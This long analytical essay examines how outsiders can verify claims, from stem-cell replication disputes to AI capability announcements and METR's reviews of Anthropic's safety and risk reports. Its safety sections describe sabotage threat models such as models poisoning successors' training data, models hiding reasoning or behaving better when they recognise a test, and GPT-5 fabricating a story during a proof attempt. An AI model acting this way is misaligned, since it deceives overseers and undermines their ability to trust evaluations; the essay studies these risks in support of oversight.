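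This objection is better than a general appeal to skill because other scientists can check both parts of it. *Resident c-kit+ cells in the heart are not cardiac stem cells* used a new set of mice, partly because of earlier doubts about the method, and found that c-kit marks cells lining the blood vessels. The later review *Recent Insights into Endogenous Mammalian Cardiac Regeneration Post-Myocardial Infarction* acknowledges the criticism of the tracing methods but reports the conclusion that these cells are not a relevant source of heart muscle.

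Other versions of the defence are harder to test. *Role of c-Kit in Myocardial Regeneration and Aging*, written after the retractions, maintains that the cells reliably form muscle "when correctly identified and expanded". That could be true, but if the only proof of correct identification is that the cells form muscle, no failed replication could count against the claim. To make the claim testable, defenders would have to specify before the experiment how to recognise the right cells and what result would change their minds.

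The most direct way to settle the skill objection is to have the people who claim the skill demonstrate it while others watch. Qi-Long Ying of the University of Southern California, who had tried STAP twice without success, proposed in March 2014 that *Nature* invite Obokata to repeat her work in an independent laboratory. RIKEN's supervised attempt was close to that. A similar test of Anversa's laboratory might have been just as revealing. Nathan Tucker, who worked there in 2011, told Reuters that he and others often could not find the c-kit cells in heart tissue, but that someone would repeat the procedure a day later and find plenty.

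## Overstated claims about what AI can do

How easily outsiders can check a capability claim depends largely on how much evidence the company publishes with it. From the easiest to check to the hardest, the main kinds are:

| Kind of claim | Example | What outsiders can do | Check that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a computer-checked proof | OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture (2026) | Run the checking program themselves | Formal proof, plus a careful reading of the statement proved |
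| A score on a public benchmark | A released model's result on a test of bug fixing | Rerun the test | Outside reruns with hidden test items |
| A place in a public ranking | Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena (2025) | See the published score, but not the discarded ones | Entries fixed in advance and every score published |
| A result from private data or an unreleased model | Google's AI chip layouts (2021) | Rebuild the method and guess the missing parts | An outside run on public test cases |
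| A figure for staff productivity | Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer (2026) | Very little | A measure fixed in advance, and full transcripts for an outside evaluator |

### Formal proof

On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company had a second version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, the next day and published both on 26 October, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). An author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whoever the author is. A mathematician who doubts a Lean proof has all of it to check, unlike a referee who doubted Hwang's DNA fingerprints and had no cells to test.

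People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that nobody has added an unproved assumption. Both checks take expertise, but far less work than following a long proof line by line. A formal proof also does not show whether the result is new, how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much help people gave it.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a public list of them that marks which are open. In October 2025 researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 links to problems on this list, or screenshots of them, and told it to search the internet for solutions.

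The first announcements about GPT-5's work on Erdős problems were careful. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

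Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. The Decoder pointed out that one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what the model had contributed and still used the phrase "found solutions". That phrase can mean either finding published solutions or solving the problems, and readers took OpenAI to mean that GPT-5 had solved them.

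GPT-5's work was impressive enough. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's later account, gives examples. GPT-5 found one solution on the first attempt, for a problem that came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations. It traced another solution to a paper that never mentions Erdős and uses different vocabulary. A third was a brief side comment between two theorems, and the main work behind it was in a separate German paper, which GPT-5 translated.

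Formal proof would not have caught the error, because the solutions were correct. Weil was wrong about who had found them, and honest researchers can make the same mistake. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about an error-correcting code that they had been curious about for years. It first produced several faulty arguments, and in one it made up a story that one of the researchers had already asked the question online. When they objected, it gave an elegant and correct proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

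A recorded literature search is the natural way to check a claim of novelty. After the October episode, Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting failed searches on the Erdős site, noting when GPT-5 and other models had found no existing solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls this a "soft certificate", because a model can miss a paper or fail to connect its own argument with one it has learned. A new query to a stronger version of GPT-5 did find Alon's paper, so it helps to run the search separately from the session that produced the proof. In Weil's case, emailing Bloom would have been enough to check the claim.

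### Test scores and rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets an open-source program and a real bug report, and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Once a company releases a model, anyone can rerun such a test, so a simple lie about the score would be risky.

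A rerun would confirm the score even if the model had learned the answers in training. The bugs come from public projects, so the repairs are often public too, and the model may be repeating them, as GPT-5 repeated Alon's proof. An outside organisation can prevent this by writing new problems, keeping them secret and scoring every model itself. It also has to replace the problems from time to time, because a company can record any that are sent to a model on its computers.

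Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, scores models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. A visitor types a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. People could only download a different version, so they could not use it to check the score. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but the ranking's organisers said it should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

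The special entry was part of a wider practice. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million Arena votes with a sample they collected from January to March 2025. They found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including those on a separate image ranking. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew about the option.

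Choosing the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

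The scores of the two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, a typical error is about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good entries would then score about two typical errors, or roughly 20 points, too high on average. That is more than the gap that contained four models. Meta's versions surely differed in quality, so some of any gain would have been real. Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores, and nobody outside the company knows how it used them.

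Most of the researchers behind the study worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking, and they disclosed this. The organisers disputed parts of the study and replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models. They have a point about private testing, because a developer usually finishes with several candidates, and votes from real users are a sensible way to choose among them. But the published score should not be the one used to make that choice. Singh and colleagues proposed that the ranking permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A company could also choose its final version, then publish its score from a fresh round of votes, whatever the result.

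Training can inflate a ranking too. Singh and colleagues trained a model on various mixtures of data and tested it on problems that resemble the Arena's. The model won 49.9% of its comparisons when 70% of the mixture came from the Arena, and 23.5% when none did. The extra data helped little on other tasks. A higher rank therefore partly reflects how much Arena data a company has, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of that data.

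### Google's chip layouts

Before engineers wire a computer chip, they decide where to put its large components, called macros. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that an AI system could do this in under six hours, with results that matched or beat human designs. The system learned by trial and error, with higher rewards for better layouts. The researchers tested it on five sections of Google's own AI chips, whose designs were secret.

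Doubts about the system began inside Google, where Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer, led a study that compared it with two methods based on simpler software. One beat it on a well-known test and the other on Google's own measure, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*. Google refused to publish the study, saying the work did not meet its standards. It dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022 and declined to say why.

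He sued, alleging that Google had misrepresented the research while negotiating a large cloud-computing deal. Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)* records that the court refused to dismiss the case because he had plausibly alleged retaliation for refusing to take part in conduct he believed was illegal. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether his allegations were true. The paper's lead authors, Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, called his complaints a "campaign of misinformation".

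Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, then tried to replicate the system from the paper and Google's released code. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports that, on three public chip designs, their rebuilt system needed 9%, 15% and 44% more wire than a commercial tool. It narrowly beat human designers on one of the three and lost on the others. The team published its data and scripts for anyone to rerun.

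Kahng had refereed the original paper and written an admiring commentary that *Nature* printed with it. In September 2023, a day after warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question, the journal retracted the commentary because Kahng had changed his mind, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Austin Smith had withdrawn his STAP commentary for a similar reason.

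Like Obokata's supporters, Google argued that critics had not run the method properly. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) argues that the San Diego team's procedure differed significantly from the published one. Google had trained the original system on twenty other chip sections before applying it to the test cases, and the San Diego team had skipped this step with its rebuilt version. This objection is serious because training on earlier designs was central to Google's claim. But the San Diego team could not have repeated that step, because Google had not released the twenty sections and its code did not support that stage.

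Google also says that it has used the system in several generations of its chips, and that the layouts have beaten those of human experts by growing margins. This is much better evidence than anything Hwang had, because the chips exist and work. It shows that the layouts are good enough to use, but not that a commercial tool would have done worse on the same section, and the comparisons with human experts are Google's own.

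*Nature* ended its re-examination in September 2024, removed the warning and published an addendum in which the authors gave some of the missing details, including the starting positions of the components. Google released a pre-trained version of the system the same day, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their senior co-author Jeff Dean have since written that *Nature* found the allegations of fraud without merit. The editors gave no public reasons, so readers cannot tell whether they thought the performance claims were sound or only that the description had been incomplete.

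Igor Markov, one of the system's most persistent critics, has his own conflict of interest. He worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, he argues that the *Nature* paper left out critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. His publisher later added a notice that it was investigating the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures.

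Both sides therefore have something to gain, but the claims can be tested without trusting either. Researchers in the field normally compare their tools on public chip designs. Google could run its system on those designs, with as much practice and computing power as it thinks necessary, and publish the layouts for others to measure. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told Communications of the ACM that people "cannot say the claims are wrong", but that Google could have published this evidence. It had not done so by 2026.

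The dispute also includes a true but misleading number. The system may well have produced a layout in under six hours, but that figure left out the time it had spent training on the other twenty sections. A customer designing one chip would have to count both, while a company designing hundreds could spread the training time over all of them.

### Lines of code and finished software

Developers of AI coding tools often describe their benefits by how much code people write with them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer one year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.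 For people who adopted all three, output rose as follows:

| What the study counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity rose 180% and releases rose 30% among the same people using the same tools. A company could truthfully advertise either figure, or the seventeenfold rise in lines of code, but any figure except the rise in releases would badly mislead a buyer who cared about finished software.

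The gains shrink because people still do much of the work at the later stages of software development, such as reviewing changes, deciding whether to accept them and preparing releases. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. They also found that new apps had become more common in four large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not increased.

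The study may understate how much the tools help. It could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so a release with fewer bugs counts the same as a poor one. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI companies gain most.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise

In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but its article uses 2021–2025 as the baseline in the introduction and 2024 in a later passage. The later passage also refers to the "typical engineer", although the figure is an average, which a few very heavy users can pull upwards.

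Anthropic itself says eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity over quality. The claim about code may be exactly true, and readers who reach this caveat will know how to interpret it. But the caveat comes long after the introduction, which uses the number as its only example of how AI is speeding up AI development.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to convert the figure into research output. The calculation goes like this:

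1. Assume that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic formula, output then rises by 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8 times.
2. Research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. If labour accounts for 55% of progress and computing for 45%, the overall pace of research rises by 2.8 to the power of 0.55, or about 1.8 times.
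3. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. An earlier METR trial very roughly suggested 1.83 times as many. With that correction, and an allowance for AI helping less with important code, researcher output rises by only about two times. The overall pace then rises by about 1.5 times.

Kwa's central estimate is that AI multiplies researcher output by about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the method. Anthropic's April 2026 system card put AI's contribution to the overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. Anthropic could therefore report an eightfold increase in code and a less than twofold increase in progress within a few months of each other, and both could be right. Anthropic has not published the method behind the lower estimate.

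The main weakness in Kwa's calculation is that it assumes researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is now quick and fun to produce, they may write a great deal that barely matters, such as a visual display of a project's tasks that nobody would have built by hand. Demirer and colleagues' results strengthen this worry. If coding and other research complemented each other as strongly as the stages of software production seem to, Kwa's formula would imply that engineers write code more than a hundred times as fast as before and spend under 4% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that code must be easier to substitute for other work. The implausible result could also mean that much of the additional code has little value.

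Employees' estimates of how much AI increases their output are weak evidence. Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with its best model as without AI. The company expected the true figure to be lower. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers used weaker tools than Anthropic's staff, often for the first time, so the size of their error may not carry over.

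Anthropic's article also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of cases. The company looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with its model Claude had made a poor choice, and asked newer models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed both results and explained that the 64% was not a fair comparison between people and AI. A headline that quoted only the 64% would suggest that the model has better judgement than the researchers.

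The best check would be a randomised trial in which some tasks are assigned to people working without AI. METR found that such trials have become difficult to run because developers prefer to use AI. Full transcripts are the next best evidence. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer alone, and METR compared this with the time people spent. Savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but METR regards these as upper limits and thinks the real gain is much smaller. People give AI the tasks it does well, including some they would not have thought worth doing by hand.

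Transcripts can still show what a total leaves out, such as abandoned work, repeated corrections and code deleted the next day. An outside evaluator would need a random sample, since a company could otherwise choose its best sessions. The company should also name its measure before the measurement period begins. Counting releases would be better than counting lines of code, and tracking a list of planned experiments would be better still, because AI cannot pad that list with extra files. METR also recommended larger staff surveys, with more careful wording and finer answer options, in its review of an Anthropic risk report (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

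Academic studies of AI's effect on productivity can also be unreliable. In May 2025, MIT asked for a widely read student paper on AI's effect on scientific discovery to be withdrawn after a confidential internal review, according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). The paper was already under consideration at a leading economics journal.

### When an inflated claim soon comes true

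In May 2026, seven months after Weil's post, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). They did not need access to the model because they could check the proof directly.

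The announcement was still inaccurate, because in October 2025 OpenAI had only ten references to other people's work. Readers who believed the post would have misjudged what GPT-5 could do that autumn.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who had tested GPT-5 on his own research, wrote in November 2025 that such models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. That stopped being true within about six months. His report was still good, because he described his own trials and limited his judgement to the present. But a sceptic could easily have turned it into a prediction for the next few years, which would have been badly wrong.

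Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Professional forecasters and the public expected far too little progress, AI experts also expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

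A company's overstatement about its current model is therefore weak evidence about what its next model will do, and a company with a good record of predictions can still misdescribe its present model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and in 2025 he said that this was "absolutely true" at his company. He then narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction had not come true. Amodei had made the claim too early, but he was right that AI's share of the code was growing, and by May 2026 Anthropic could attribute more than 80% of the code it merged to Claude, by a count it considers conservative.

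Fast progress makes it harder to judge later whether the original evidence supported a claim, because a valid objection in October can look like a quibble by May. A company could prevent this by giving an outside body a dated copy of its evidence when it announces the result, including the prompts, the number of attempts, the failures and the literature search. An auditor could then tell whether the claim was justified at the time, even after other models could do the same thing.

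## Safety claims by AI labs and the evaluators who check them

Safety claims usually assert that something is absent, so no single result can establish them the way one correct proof can show that a model is able to solve a hard problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

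Testers can support a claim that a model doesn't act dangerously only by looking hard for dangerous actions and finding none. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 runs typical of ordinary use, testers can be 95% confident that it acts dangerously in fewer than about three runs in a thousand. At a million runs a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 dangerous actions daily. To be equally confident of fewer than one a day, testers would need about three million runs with no dangerous actions.

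The test runs may not be typical either, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument and accepts that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The evidence behind a safety claim also tends to be private, since it consists largely of internal test results, monitoring logs and details of training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all of it: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but the secrecy would also make a weak argument harder for outsiders to spot.

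Customers are unlikely to catch false safety claims. A company that buys an AI coding tool soon finds out whether the code works, but hardly any customer will ever test whether a model refuses to help someone make a chemical weapon. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. It also raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Customers would very likely have complained about a fault in a product's main function within eleven months.

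Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She has a point, because a company that calls a danger "very unlikely" without giving a number can keep using the phrase after almost any finding.

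### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments since 2025, on terms that changed from one review to the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that these models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and gave three reasons for doubting all of them: the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

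Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests and interviews with key employees. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions its judgement depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, because a model may act on a bad aim without writing it down. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems that METR raised.

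METR also judged the redactions, which at that time were small and covered technical details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data. METR asked whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the withheld information on how much its models had grown. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate, but did not disclose the estimate itself.

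METR's review was a better check than Hwang's referees could offer, because METR could question staff and read internal documents. But Anthropic still chose and supplied the evidence, and METR said in October 2025 that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. A checklist works only if the company answers it truthfully, and Hwang could easily have given false answers.

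In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. METR (2026) published one review of the 11 February version and another of a revised version it received on 3 March. An appendix explained how the two reviews differed, so readers could see what had changed. When Anthropic improved its report on Opus 4 before publication, readers could see only how many issues Anthropic had resolved.

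METR's May 2026 review was much harsher. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. That section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research in any field. METR noted that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR thought the survey had too few participants, offered answer choices that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from people about how much AI helps them. The sample was so small that even if all 16 participants had been chosen at random from the staff and had answered that the model could not replace a researcher, as many as 17% of their colleagues might still have thought it could.

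Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error hardly changed the result, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and nobody could have found it from the summary alone. METR's larger objection, to the argument as a whole, was that AI could greatly speed up research, and so create danger, long before it replaced researchers completely.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but stronger than the evidence it presented could justify.

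In September METR (2026) published a short assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days, with access to the model's written reasoning. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, then approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed all this in a note at the top, so readers can judge how much weight to give the result.

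In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company was checking the text.

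A company's power to veto a review reduces the value of the published reviews even if the company never uses it, because readers do not know whether it blocked others. Readers of Meta's score on Chatbot Arena had a similar problem, since they did not know how many other versions the company had tried. There is no sign that Anthropic ever blocked one of METR's reviews, but readers have to take that on trust as long as Anthropic has the power to do so.

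### Six evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them.

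The White House accord that AI companies signed later that month contains a weaker promise. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's description doesn't specify how much the evaluators may see or whether a company can stop them from publishing, so a company could probably keep the pledge by hiring a friendly firm for two weeks.

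Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without the company's approval. But Anthropic can still require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

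Losing the veto is a real concession, because Anthropic could no longer do what the Karolinska Institute did in 2015, when it overruled its investigator and announced the opposite conclusion to the press without him. Continuous access also removes much of the delay that Bengt Gerdin faced while he waited for patients' records. An evaluator with the same access as the risk team can tell whether the published report matches what the team knew, but it has to find on its own anything the team missed, such as the gap in the classifiers. It also may not see information that executives have kept from the team.

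### What METR found in November

On 5 November METR published two documents from its first work with this deeper access. One reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

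METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate came largely from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

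When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. It wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were about 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work.

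These caveats disappeared quickly. In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News opened its summary by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year before. That is roughly METR's central estimate, but without the limit to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research, meant to alert it that AI is changing the pace of its work before the change becomes dangerous. The threshold is crossed when progress has doubled compared with the time before AI assistance. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

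Anthropic's public report was more confident than the private version that METR read. Brinsa (2026) compares their wording in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

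Anthropic can defend the public wording, because its best estimate was below two and it expected the true figure to be lower still. But nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the company left out the one sentence that bore directly on the threshold. The warnings about Macchiarini lost detail in much the same way before they reached the vice-chancellor, but in Anthropic's case an outside evaluator had the private text and could point out the difference.

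The definition of the threshold is also somewhat open to interpretation. If the overall pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. On METR's central figures for October, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if all the acceleration counts, but not if only AI's share does. A company that writes its own thresholds can decide what counts after seeing the numbers, so it should settle this in advance.

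### Most of the best evidence redacted

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose whether there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This seems much broader than the limited kinds of redaction that Anthropic described in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so older terms may explain the difference.

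Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI-driven research is dangerous because it moves too fast for people to control, publishing the methods that make it fast could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

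The redactions matter most where METR had to use its judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers lose little by seeing only the result of a clear measurement, but when experts interpret evidence differently, readers need to see it to judge whether METR's interpretation was sensible.

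METR did what it could within these limits. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Macchiarini's articles on the plastic windpipes gave readers no sign of what they had left out. Marking omissions is much better because later investigators can see where to look.

Cotra wants evaluators to go further and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the argument. Readers could also check the evaluators' judgement, though they would still have to trust them not to lie. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard, though it left out the prompts METR used in its analysis. The November assessment falls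 well short of it.

Cotra also doubts that verifying companies' claims should come first, since companies make so few precise ones. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions about risk themselves and produce new evidence. The November assessment did some of this, since METR measured the pace of research instead of only checking Anthropic's account of it. The two approaches can support each other, as METR's own calculation helped it show that "not yet by a factor of 2" was too confident.

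### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much it could have caught. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 | Would it survive deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI | No |
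| 2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Proposed as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Not reliably |
| 3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | Harder to deceive, but no guarantee |
| 4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out deception that would matter to the conclusion | Not yet feasible | Yes |

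METR's reviews before autumn 2026 fit level 1, because they relied on documents and answers from Anthropic. The arrangement with six embedded staff looks like a move towards level 2. Neither level would reliably detect a company's deliberate deception of its auditors, and Brundage and colleagues think only level 4 could rule it out. In terms of the four medical cases, levels 1 and 2 should catch a careless survey or an overconfident summary, and might well catch a missing stent. They might not catch Hwang, who had staff, records and DNA fingerprints ready to support a false story.

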